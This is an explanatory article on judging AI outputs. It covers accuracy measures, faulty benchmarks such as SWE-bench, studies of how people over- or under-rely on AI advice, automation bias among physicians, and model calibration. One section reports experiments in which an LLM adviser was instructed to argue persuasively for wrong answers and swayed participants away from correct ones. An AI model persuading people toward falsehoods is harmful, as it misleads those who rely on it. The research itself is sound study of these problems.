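# Evaluating AI outputs: how far to trust them, where they go wrong and how much error is acceptable

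## What can evaluating an AI output tell the person who uses it?

Evaluation is the measurement of how well an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or a single piece of its work, serves a stated purpose. Much of it uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Developers run their models on benchmarks and publish the scores. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 research articles on benchmarks, points out that the scores also help developers decide which changes to a model count as improvements. People who use AI systems need evaluation for a different reason. They have to decide what to do with a particular output, meaning whatever the system has returned for use, such as an answer, a summary, a label, a report or the result of a chain of actions.

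A person who uses an AI output has to decide how far to rely on it, where to look for mistakes, and whether the remaining error matters for their purpose. How far to rely on it depends on how likely it is to be right. Where to look depends on where errors are most common. If a system that transcribes letters goes wrong almost only on faded ink, a checker should start with the faded letters. Whether the remaining error matters depends on how much harm it would do, which no test of the system measures. A wrong house number does far more harm in a call for an ambulance than in a list of sights to visit.

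In practice people confuse how likely an output is to be right with how much error they can accept. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, about large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. One respondent wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", and put the figure at 70–80% for information that has to be correct. A person can accept less risk of error when an answer has to be correct, but the answer is no less likely to be right. The respondent's percentages mix trust, which is a belief about whether the system will give right answers, with reliance, which is acting on what it returns. A person can do one without the other, and over-reliance means accepting a wrong output, whether or not the person trusts the system.

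### An error rate and the answer in hand

Most published evaluations test systems, not single outputs. A tester runs the system on many cases, compares each output with a reference answer (the answer that counts as right for scoring, usually one that people supplied) and reports how often the system is right. If it is right 95 times in 100, a user still can't tell from that rate whether a particular output is one of the five errors. The user can find out by checking the output itself, for example by redoing a sum or looking up a court case.

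A system's overall error rate may not give the right odds for a particular answer, because errors aren't spread evenly across tasks. Microsoft's *ADeLe* describes a method that rates each task from 0 to 5 on how much it demands of 18 abilities, such as attention, reasoning and knowledge of a field, and rates models on the same abilities. The same model can score above 90% on "reasoning" tests that demand little and below 15% on those that demand a lot. By comparing the two sets of ratings, the researchers could predict with about 88% accuracy whether models such as GPT-4o, which is now old, would succeed on unfamiliar tasks. This brings a system-level measurement much closer to the single case, but it still gives only odds, so a user who needs to know whether an answer is right has to check it.

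A model's answer can also depend on how a question is worded. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked more than twenty models the same questions in several wordings. Other models had judged these wordings equivalent, and human annotators agreed with those judgements on about 97% of the pairs they examined. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the typical model answered 37% of the questions correctly in some wordings and wrongly in others. For about 11% of the questions, the benchmark's own wording gave the opposite result from most of the alternatives. Many of the models were small or are no longer current, so these percentages may be lower for the strongest systems. Users of those systems still face the same problem, because a benchmark tests only one phrasing of a question and they will type a different one.

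### Ten thousand documents

The usual measures are easiest to explain with an example. Suppose an archive holds 10,000 documents, of which 1,000 are relevant to an inquiry. A model sorts them and marks 900 of the relevant documents as relevant, missing 100. It also wrongly marks 450 of the 9,000 irrelevant ones as relevant.

| | Model marks it | Model leaves it unmarked | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
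| Relevant | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Not relevant | 450 | 8,550 | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,350 | 8,650 | 10,000 |

Five common measures come out of these four inner cells.

| Measure | What it is | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Accuracy | Share of all documents sorted correctly | (900 + 8,550) / 10,000 | 94.5% |
| Recall, or sensitivity | Share of relevant documents that the model finds | 900 / 1,000 | 90% |
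| Specificity | Share of irrelevant documents that the model leaves unmarked | 8,550 / 9,000 | 95% |
| Precision | Share of marked documents that are relevant | 900 / 1,350 | 66.7% |
| F1 score | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.667 × 0.9 / (0.667 + 0.9) | about 0.77 |

Accuracy, the figure people quote most readily, is close to useless here. A program that marked nothing would sort 9,000 of the 10,000 documents correctly and score 90%. Accuracy suits a user when all mistakes are equally serious and neither class is rare.

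A lawyer who must hand over every relevant document to the other side cares about recall, since each of the 100 missed documents could be a breach of that duty. Someone who has to read every document the model marks cares about precision, because a third of that reading will be wasted. Specificity matters to the people affected by false marks. If an office withholds every marked file from the public, it wrongly withholds 5% of the harmless ones. The F1 score is mostly useful to a developer who wants one number to compare two versions of the sorter. It gives precision and recall equal weight, which few users would do, and it leaves out the 8,550 documents that the model correctly left unmarked.

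A researcher who only wants the number of relevant documents can also be misled, because counting the marks gives 1,350, which is 35% too many. Comparisons between groups of documents can go wrong too. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) warn in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* that even a labeller with 95% accuracy can distort an analysis if its errors are related to the things under study. Researchers have developed corrections for label error for this reason.

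The table is also a better guide than accuracy to whether a single document has been labelled correctly. Two in three marked documents are relevant, and 98.8% of unmarked ones are irrelevant. A checker can find every false mark by opening the 1,350 marked documents, but finding all 100 missed documents would mean opening the 8,650 unmarked ones, of which only about one in 87 is relevant.

Two AI systems can be equally accurate but tend to make opposite errors. *NIBench* (2026) tests AI agents (models that can use tools and act in several steps) on brain-imaging research. The agents judged whether the evidence supported a claim, contradicted it or left it undetermined. With access to the data, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 73.1%. Each made 29 errors, but in 18 of Claude's it drew a firm conclusion that the evidence did not warrant, while in 22 of GPT-6 Astra's it held back a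 conclusion that the evidence did support. That difference should matter a good deal to a scientist choosing between them, who would know to check Claude's firm conclusions and GPT-6 Astra's refusals to conclude.

### When the reference answer is wrong

This arithmetic assumes that somebody knows which 1,000 documents are relevant. Usually people have read them and decided, and people make mistakes. Suppose the readers overlooked 150 relevant documents that the model correctly marked. Then 150 of its 450 "false" marks were right, and its true precision is 78%, higher than the published figure. If the model instead missed those 150 documents too, the published figures would be the same, but its true recall would be 900 out of 1,150, or 78%, not the 90% in the table.

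Even experts make errors of this sort. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each with a definite answer from a specialist. Several of GPT-6 Astra's correct answers at first looked wrong. When the researchers went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and the agent's answers matched the corrected ones. Its final score was 49 out of 50, though this came from a single run and another might differ a little. The errors were found because the answers disagreed, and when an agent and an answer key share a mistake, nothing prompts anyone to look again.

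Automatic tests, like other reference answers, can be wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems, and a model passes one if its change to the code satisfies hidden tests. Three human reviewers vetted each problem, yet Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the research group's page on the benchmark, gives an earlier estimate that 5–10% of the problems contained errors. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently. Engineers found serious faults in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function with a particular name that the description never mentioned, so they rejected working fixes that used another name. The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because the audited problems were chosen for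 being hard for the model. But it amounts to about 82 problems, so at least 16% of the full set is faulty. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor, then had to withdraw the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken too. This time, some tests reject correct work, while others check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. Leading models had reached a pass rate of 80.3%, but only about 70% of the tasks are sound, so at least ten points of that score must come from broken ones.

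### Why a published score may not carry over

Even with perfect reference answers, a score shows only how a model performed on that test. The ADeLe Team, whose ability ratings are described above, point out that relying on an average score means assuming that test conditions match the conditions of use, and that this assumption no longer holds for models that people use for almost everything.

A different mix of cases is enough to make a tool's results differ from its published ones. Suppose the document sorter has the same 90% recall and 95% specificity on a second archive of 10,000 documents, of which only 100 are relevant. It finds 90 relevant documents and wrongly marks 495 others. Accuracy rises slightly to 95%, but precision falls from 67% to 15%. A user who chose the sorter for its published precision would find that more than five in six of its marks are false.

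Often the benchmark does not contain the user's task. *AI Evals*, hamel.dev's guide for engineers who build AI products, gives the example of an agent that cancels customers' orders. Its builders need to know whether it picks the right order and whether it waits for the cancellation to go through before telling the customer. A high score on a graduate-level science benchmark does little to help them find out.

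The user's standard may also be stricter than the test's, so an output that passes may not be good enough to use. METR, which evaluates AI models, studied this in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers, the people who decide what enters a software project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes ("PRs", or pull requests) to code from SWE-bench Verified without knowing who or what had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the automated tests, for reasons ranging from untidy style to a failure to fix the problem. METR allowed for maintainers being fussy and inconsistent, since they accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had actually adopted. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and could not revise their work after comments, so the result is not an estimate of what current agents can do.

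Models can also score higher on a benchmark if they saw its problems in training. OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce details of some SWE-bench Verified problems or their solutions, evidently from training. Models don't have this advantage on a user's own unpublished problem.

### Why good writing is a poor guide

Someone with no relevant score and no time to check can judge an answer only by how it reads, which is an unreliable guide to the quality of its content. In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran 178 real requests from users of a scientific AI service through nine models. On a ten-point scale, scientific accuracy averaged 6.22 and communication 7.33. The most common fault was overclaiming, which appeared in 31% of assessments. The researchers work for the company that sells the service, and the graders were language models working without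 reference answers, so the exact figures deserve some caution. However, accuracy scored lower than communication for all nine models.

Readers tend to respond to how an answer is presented. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), citing work by Steyvers and colleagues, reports that longer answers raise users' confidence even when the answers are less accurate. In the user study *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants who found a model's written reasoning helpful tended to think its answer was correct. The more convincing the explanations were, the worse participants became at spotting wrong answers.

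The survey by Ryser and colleagues suggests how such errors go unnoticed. Among respondents who had come across hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), 58% named poor content quality as the main sign by which they recognized them. Looking for this sign helps people catch answers that look wrong, but not false answers with a clear structure and a plausible source. People who rely on it may never learn how many of those they have accepted.

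## Do people rely on AI answers when they should, and how is this measured?

In an experiment, unlike in most everyday use, researchers know which answers are right. They show people advice from an AI system, make sure some of it is wrong, and record how people respond.

These studies measure reliance, not trust. The usual distinction between the two comes from research on autopilots and factory controls that long predates chatbots. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, describe trust as an attitude that matters when the outcome is uncertain and people stand to lose something. Trust makes reliance more likely but does not determine it. Operators may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or doubt it but use it anyway because they have too much else to do.

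Lee and See argue that trust in a system should match what it can do, which they call calibration. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capability, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

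Lee and See want trust to have resolution and specificity as well as the right average level. Trust has resolution when a large difference in capability produces a large difference in trust, and specificity when it attaches to particular functions. A user with specific trust might let a chatbot shorten a letter but not supply the legal citations in it.

How much people say they trust a system is a weak predictor of whether they will follow it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' stated willingness to rely on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations, which means it accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they did so. People who based their decisions on the underlying evidence tended to report relying on the system less.

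### Four outcomes and two ratios

Behaviour is also hard to interpret, because a person who gives the same answer as an AI system may have given that answer anyway. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, dealt with this by having people answer alone, see the advice, and then decide whether to change their answer. Their measures use only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differ and one of them is right.

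*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) sets out the four possible outcomes. The last column below gives invented counts for one person who disagreed with an AI system 60 times.

| First answer | AI advice | What the person does | Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Wrong | Right | Switches | Correct reliance on the AI | 30 |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the first answer | Under-reliance | 10 |
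| Right | Wrong | Keeps the first answer | Correct self-reliance | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Switches | Over-reliance | 12 |

Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer, out of all cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right. Here it is 30 / 40 = 0.75. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person kept their own answer, out of all cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong. Here it is 8 / 20 = 0.40. This person follows most of the good advice but also most of the bad advice.

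Both ratios would ideally be 1. A person who always follows the AI scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and one who always ignores it scores the reverse. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) describe this ideal as following advice if and only if it is correct, and note that people in experiments often can't do this.

Counting how often people follow advice doesn't show whether they follow it when it is right. The person in the table switched to the AI's answer 42 times out of 60. Someone else could also switch 42 times, but in all 40 cases where the AI was right and only 2 of the 20 where it was wrong. That person's ratios would be 1 and 0.90.

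Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used these ratios with 46 physicians working in dermatology. The physicians answered 736 questions alone, then saw an LLM-based assistant's answer with its cited sources and could revise their own. They accepted the assistant's correct answer in 110 of the 171 cases where they had been wrong (0.643), and kept their own correct answer in 31 of the 48 cases where the assistant was wrong (0.646). So they could tell good advice from bad to some extent, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

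### Following too often, or following the wrong answers

The physicians would have done even better by accepting all of the assistant's answers without reading them. The study's counts imply that the assistant was right in 644 of the 736 cases (87.5%), about five percentage points above the physicians' average with its help. Their relative self-reliance would then have been zero.

A high score for a person using AI is therefore poor evidence that the person can recognize its mistakes. Someone who can't tell which answers are wrong may even do best by always following the AI, as long as it is much more accurate than they are. But they will then catch none of its errors, even if they move to a task it does badly.

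*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates how much people rely on a system from how well they choose when to rely on it. It compares real people with an imaginary rational decision-maker who sees the case, the person's first answer and the AI's advice. This decision-maker knows how likely each answer is to be right, given that information, and always picks the one more likely to be right. Its average score is the *rational benchmark*. The *rational baseline* is the average score from either always following the AI or always keeping the human answer, whichever is higher. The difference between the baseline and the benchmark is the most that case-by-case judgement could add.

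People usually fall short of the benchmark, and the framework splits the shortfall into two losses. The *reliance loss* is how much worse the rational decision-maker would do if it had to follow the AI exactly as often as the person did but could still choose the best cases for doing so. This loss comes from relying on the AI too much or too little overall. The rest of the shortfall is the *discrimination loss*, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases.

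If R is the benchmark, R₀ the baseline, Rₘ the restricted decision-maker's score and B the person's score, then

reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀)

Suppose, for simplicity, that in each of the example's 60 disagreements a perfect reasoner could tell from the available information which answer was right.

| Policy over the 60 disagreements | Right answers |
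|---|---:|
| Always keep one's own answer | 20 |
| Always follow the AI (baseline, R₀) | 40 |
| The person in the example (B) | 38 |
| Perfect choice, but following the AI 42 times (Rₘ) | 58 |
| Perfect choice (benchmark, R) | 60 |

The person followed the AI 42 times, when 40 would have been ideal. They lost 2 answers by following it slightly too often, a reliance loss of 2 / 20 = 0.1, and 20 answers by following it in the wrong cases, a discrimination loss of 20 / 20 = 1. Telling this person to trust the AI a little less would barely help, because they need something that shows them which answers to doubt.

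Even a perfect reasoner can't recognize every error, so researchers have to estimate the benchmark. Guo and colleagues' main estimate is an upper limit, which treats each case as more predictable than it really is. They repeated the analysis with a more cautious estimate and reached the same conclusions.

They then re-analysed three published experiments. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, and always following the AI would have beaten their average score in almost every condition. The benchmark was barely higher than the score from always following the AI, because the human answers contained little information that the AI's did not. The experiment was therefore badly suited to showing whether people and AI do better together than apart, however well the participants performed.

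Another experiment used multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test, with an AI about as accurate as the participants. People working with the AI did better than either alone. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made participants rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues agree that participants followed it more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from misjudging which questions to follow it on. In the remaining experiment, on predicting whether defendants would be re-arrested, people did better when they estimated a probability than when they answered yes or no.

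The framework also explains how the same group can rely on an assistant too little on average and too much in particular cases. In the 219 cases where either the physician or the assistant was right, but not both, the assistant was right 78% of the time. The physicians gave up their own answer in only 58% of these cases, which suggests that they relied on the assistant too little overall. Yet in 17 cases they abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one, which is over-reliance by any definition.

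Researchers have not settled on one set of measures. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that used objective measures of appropriate reliance. Ten followed Schemmer's approach, and two measured whether the technology's influence was helpful or harmful. The other ten used an older definition, under which a person over-relies whenever they receive wrong advice and their final answer is wrong. This definition counts people as over-relying even if they had made the same mistake before they saw the advice. Papers that use different definitions can therefore report very different over-reliance rates for the same behaviour.

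The 22 reviewed experiments also differ from ordinary use. Twenty recruited novices, and seven used a simulated AI. Twenty asked participants to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, which the ratios require. People who put a question to a chatbot often have no answer of their own yet, so the ratios can't measure their reliance on it.

### Do people learn which adviser to believe?

Someone who can't judge an answer directly might still learn from the system's track record. Jones, Wong and colleagues tested this in four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and got about half of them right. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers.

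In most of the experiments, the researchers instructed an LLM adviser to argue for a particular answer, true or false, as persuasively as possible. Participants knew only that it might not always be correct. Over the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The table gives the percentage of participants who finally chose the adviser's answer in that conversation.

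| Experiment and type of advice | Adviser always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1: LLM, feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: LLM, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: LLM, feedback | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: LLM, no feedback | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: one-line hint, feedback | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: one-line hint, no feedback | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: LLM, feedback | 90% | 55% | – |
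| 4: human, feedback | 51% | 45% | – |

In Experiment 1, researchers told 123 students the correct answer after each conversation. The students accepted the answer of an adviser with a perfect record more often than that of one that had been wrong every time. Even so, 61% accepted the answer of an LLM that had misled them four times in a row. The last question was the one they had felt least sure about, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have changed their answer by chance.

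Experiment 2 was the same, except that its 128 students never learned the correct answers. The adviser's record now made no difference to how often they gave in, but in a questionnaire afterwards they still rated the always-right adviser as wrong less often than the others. This is the gap between trust and reliance that Lee and See describe.

The people in these two experiments took part at different times, so other differences between the groups might have affected the results. In Experiment 3 the researchers therefore assigned 420 students at random to receive feedback or not. They also made persuasion harder by having the adviser always argue for the wrong answer on the last question, which the participant had answered correctly with an average confidence of 95%.

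Again, the LLM's record made a clear difference only when participants received feedback. With feedback, they gave way to the previously reliable LLM 67% of the time and to the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the unreliable LLM persuaded slightly more people than the reliable one, though chance could explain the difference.

An assistant's good record can also do harm. After the assistant had been right four times, 67% of these participants gave up a correct answer they had been nearly certain of because of what it told them.

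Some participants in Experiment 3 saw only a one-line hint naming an answer. Hints persuaded far fewer people than conversations did, but feedback changed the influence of both in much the same way. People may be learning that a source is usually right, with rapport playing little part.

Experiment 4 compared an LLM with human advisers. All 263 decision-makers received feedback, and the adviser's previous record was either perfect or half right. Overall, people ended up with the LLM's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. A perfect record made the LLM much more persuasive but made little difference for the human advisers. The LLM's messages were about four times as long as the humans', and 94% of the people who talked to it guessed afterwards that it was an AI.

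Schemmer's ratios can also describe these results, because the questions had two options and the last adviser always disagreed, so exactly one side was right each time. In Experiment 4, participants accepted 78% of the LLM's true answers and 63% of its false ones, giving a relative AI reliance of 0.78 and a relative self-reliance of 0.37. For human advisers, the figures are 0.65 and 0.67. Participants accepted correct answers more often from the LLM, but they also gave up their own correct answers much more often. They seem to have been better at telling when a human was wrong than when the LLM was, although the sample is too small to be sure.

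Participants in the study by Jones and colleagues mostly believed the adviser from the start, and feedback worked chiefly by reducing their reliance on bad advisers. The researchers had expected people to start out wary and gain trust as an adviser proved reliable. In ordinary use such feedback is often missing, because people ask chatbots about things they don't know, and advice on a diet or a career may take years to prove wrong, if it ever does.

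Participants had some ability to spot falsehoods unaided. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, when participants who received no feedback disagreed with the LLM on questions they felt confident about, they ended up siding with it 81% of the time when it was right and 48% of the time when it was wrong. But resisting a false answer in an earlier conversation did not make them warier in the last one.

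The experiments probably overstate how often an ordinary assistant would mislead people, because the assistant they used had instructions to deceive and argued its case for up to five minutes. This does not affect the comparison between people with and without feedback, which Experiment 3 repeated with random assignment.

### Giving up on "I don't know"

Jones's participants had to choose one of two answers. Outside the laboratory, people can also decide they don't know enough to answer, but a chatbot's reply may make them less likely to do so. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, measured this in five experiments with 3,132 participants.

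All participants answered the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an Italian animation, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could also consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose questions that the model answered wrongly almost every time, so that people who followed its advice would not just be making sensible use of a reliable tool.

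In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, and people with access to it declined 6% of the time. Some requests to the model had failed, so the researchers repeated the experiment with model answers they had saved in advance. This time the rates were 44% without AI and 3% with it.

Access to the AI also made people less accurate. Where no money was at stake, participants without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, and those with it only 9.2%. Accuracy would not have fallen if they had used the advice only to replace an "I don't know", so they must have given up some answers they would otherwise have got right. In one experiment, participants also rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and the average was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it.

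The researchers then paid participants 10 cents for each correct answer, took away 10 cents for each wrong one, and did neither for declining to answer. Answering was therefore worthwhile only if the answer was more likely to be right than wrong. Participants with AI consulted it less often and became more accurate, but they still rarely declined. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically. With money at stake, people who saw it answered "I don't know" 7% of the time, were right 14% of the time and were wrong 79% of the time, losing an average of about 6.5 cents a question. People without AI declined 39% of the time and were right 27% of the time, losing an average of less than one cent a question.

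Marcoccia and colleagues made sure that the AI's advice was bad, so the drop in accuracy does not estimate the average effect of AI advice. Newer models, including GPT-5.5, often answered most of these questions correctly, and people who followed them would presumably have done better. Nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers drop as much when the AI is usually right. If they do, losing those answers would do little harm on most questions but a good deal on the few that the AI gets wrong.

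### Do experts resist bad advice?

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Automation bias means accepting a machine's recommendation uncritically. All 44 physicians in the trial had completed 20 hours of training on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT as well as ordinary medical sources.

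Half the physicians received ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Three assessors who did not know which group each physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. Scores averaged 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with the planted errors, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Physicians who received the planted errors also named the right diagnosis as their top choice less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%.

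These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained an error. If the planted errors did not lower scores in the other three, they lowered scores in the affected cases by about 28 points. Using the advice was optional, and about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Neither training nor free choice protected them from the errors, but warnings may help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial with 72 physicians in which accuracy cues raised scores by 7.6 points.

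A trial with errors in half its cases can show how physicians respond to bad advice, but not how often bad advice harms patients, which also depends on how often the system is wrong. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists read lung samples with and without help from an image-analysis model, which was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%). Assistance corrected 477 wrong diagnoses and made 32 readings less accurate. Only 12 of those 32 met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting the model's error.

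The two trials don't conflict, because people may be bad at catching a system's errors and still gain from using it if the errors are rare. The pathology result would not apply to a system with a higher error rate, or to a hospital whose patients differ from those in the trial.

### When people reject good advice

Under-reliance gets less attention than over-reliance, partly because ignoring a correct chatbot answer usually goes unnoticed, while copying a wrong one can embarrass someone in public.

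Psychologists call reluctance to use a computer's advice "algorithm aversion." Jones and colleagues cite 2015 work by Dietvorst and others, who found that people sometimes trust computers less than would be rational. They also cite 2019 research by Logg and others, who found the opposite and named it "algorithm appreciation." Which tendency people show seems to depend on the task and on what they have seen the system do, rather than on a fixed trait of people in general.

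People also undervalue advice from other humans. Marcoccia and colleagues cite research showing that people typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's estimate, although moving halfway would make them more accurate. Overconfidence can also contribute. Von Felten and colleagues cite research in which people who overestimated their own ability tended to under-rely on AI when they themselves were wrong.

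In Chanda's study, physicians lost more correct answers by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. They kept a wrong answer in 61 cases where the assistant was right, and gave up a right answer in 17 cases where it was wrong. The rates were almost the same, 36% and 35%, but the assistant was right far more often than wrong, so there was much more good advice to reject. Chanda and colleagues treat abandoning a correct answer as the more dangerous error. That seems fair when the physician's own plan was safe and the AI's was not. But a missed melanoma does the patient the same harm whether or not the AI contributed to the mistake.

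Other medical trials show signs of under-reliance that are harder to interpret. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some physicians access to GPT-4 and others only conventional resources. The two groups scored about the same on diagnostic reasoning, but GPT-4 alone scored more than 15 percentage points above the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes later trials, including one from 2026 in which physicians improved with AI but did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

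Physicians in such trials may have seen the right diagnosis and rejected it, or they may have asked the model poor questions and never seen it. The total scores don't show which happened. To count rejected advice, researchers would need to record each physician's first answer, the model's advice and the physician's final decision, as Chanda and colleagues did.

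## What helps users tell right answers from wrong ones?

People who follow an AI system when it is wrong need some sign of which answers to doubt. The model can state how confident it is, and the interface can add other signs, such as links to sources or a warning. A sign that only makes people warier of every answer is of limited use, because they may then reject as many right answers as wrong ones.

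### How calibration is measured

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Researchers test this with a reliability table, which groups answers into bands by stated confidence and lists the average confidence in each band next to the share of answers that were right.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested whether ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra could predict which problems it could solve. They asked the model to list 100 open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and to state a probability for each. The model then worked on them for about three weeks in August 2026. The researchers removed problems that someone had already solved or that lacked a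 clear statement, leaving 87. The model solved nine of these, with computer-checked proofs.

| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated probability | Solved | Share solved | Gap in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 4.8% | 47.7 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5.3% | 56.8 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 17.6% | 54.8 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 37.5% | 45.0 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 0% | 90.0 |

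The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each band weighted by the number of cases in it:

ECE = (42 × 47.7 + 19 × 56.8 + 17 × 54.8 + 8 × 45.0 + 1 × 90.0) / 87 = 51.3 points

Researchers usually write this as 0.513. A perfectly calibrated model would score zero. The measure ignores the direction of each gap, so an underconfident model can score as badly as an overconfident one. Here the model was overconfident, since the stated probabilities add up to about 54 solved problems and it solved nine.

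The model also chose the problems itself, which probably widened the gap. If its estimates are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, a list of problems with high estimates will include more of the ones it overrated. Its confidence might be less inflated on questions from users.

### Calibration and ranking

Good calibration doesn't guarantee that confidence scores will help users find errors. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 80 right and gives 80% confidence every time. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but a user can't tell from the scores which 20 answers are wrong. Suppose another model gives 99% confidence for every right answer and 98% for every wrong one. It is badly overconfident about its mistakes, but a user who noticed the pattern could identify them all.

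*CALIBER* (2026) therefore recommends reporting the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) alongside ECE. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

The reliability table is enough for a rough calculation. Pairing each of the 9 solved problems with each of the 78 unsolved ones gives 702 pairs. The solved problem is in the higher band in 430 pairs, in the lower band in 117 and in the same band in 155. Counting each tie as half gives (430 + 77.5) / 702, or about 0.72. Khaitan and colleagues got 0.714 using the exact probabilities.

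The model's confidence was useful for choosing problems, even though its percentages were far too high. It solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it had given at least a 75% chance (24%), and 5 of the other 70 (7%). A mathematician with time for only 17 problems would do well to choose that group, but should expect about four solutions rather than 13 or more. A developer could similarly have a system answer only when its confidence is above a chosen level.

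### How well current models do

Results vary a good deal between models. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compares them on a private set of multiple-choice questions using the Brier score, the average squared difference between a model's stated probability of being right and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better, and stating 50% every time would score 0.25. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 0.103, and was right more often than its stated confidence implied. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367. Larger models and those that reasoned for longer were generally better calibrated, but newer models were not always better.

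Models that state the same confidence can also differ in accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested models with a short quiz on reading charts. GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro stated nearly the same average confidence, 97.9% and 97.8%, but GPT-5.6-sol was right 97.1% of the time and Gemini only 84.3%. Fable 5 was also right 97.1% of the time, but its average stated confidence was 89.3%. A user who chose between models by stated confidence would therefore have preferred Gemini's answers to Fable's, even though Fable was right more often.

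Sánchez also tested six models as agents on 41 harder questions about a folder of financial documents, with three attempts at each. When the folder held only relevant documents, Fable 5's accuracy was 89.4% and Gemini's was 85.2%. Adding many irrelevant documents lowered these to 77.9% and 67.5%. Sánchez reports that stated confidence was much the same for right and wrong answers. Several of the study's conclusions depend on how strictly the grading program marked answers, so small differences between models mean little.

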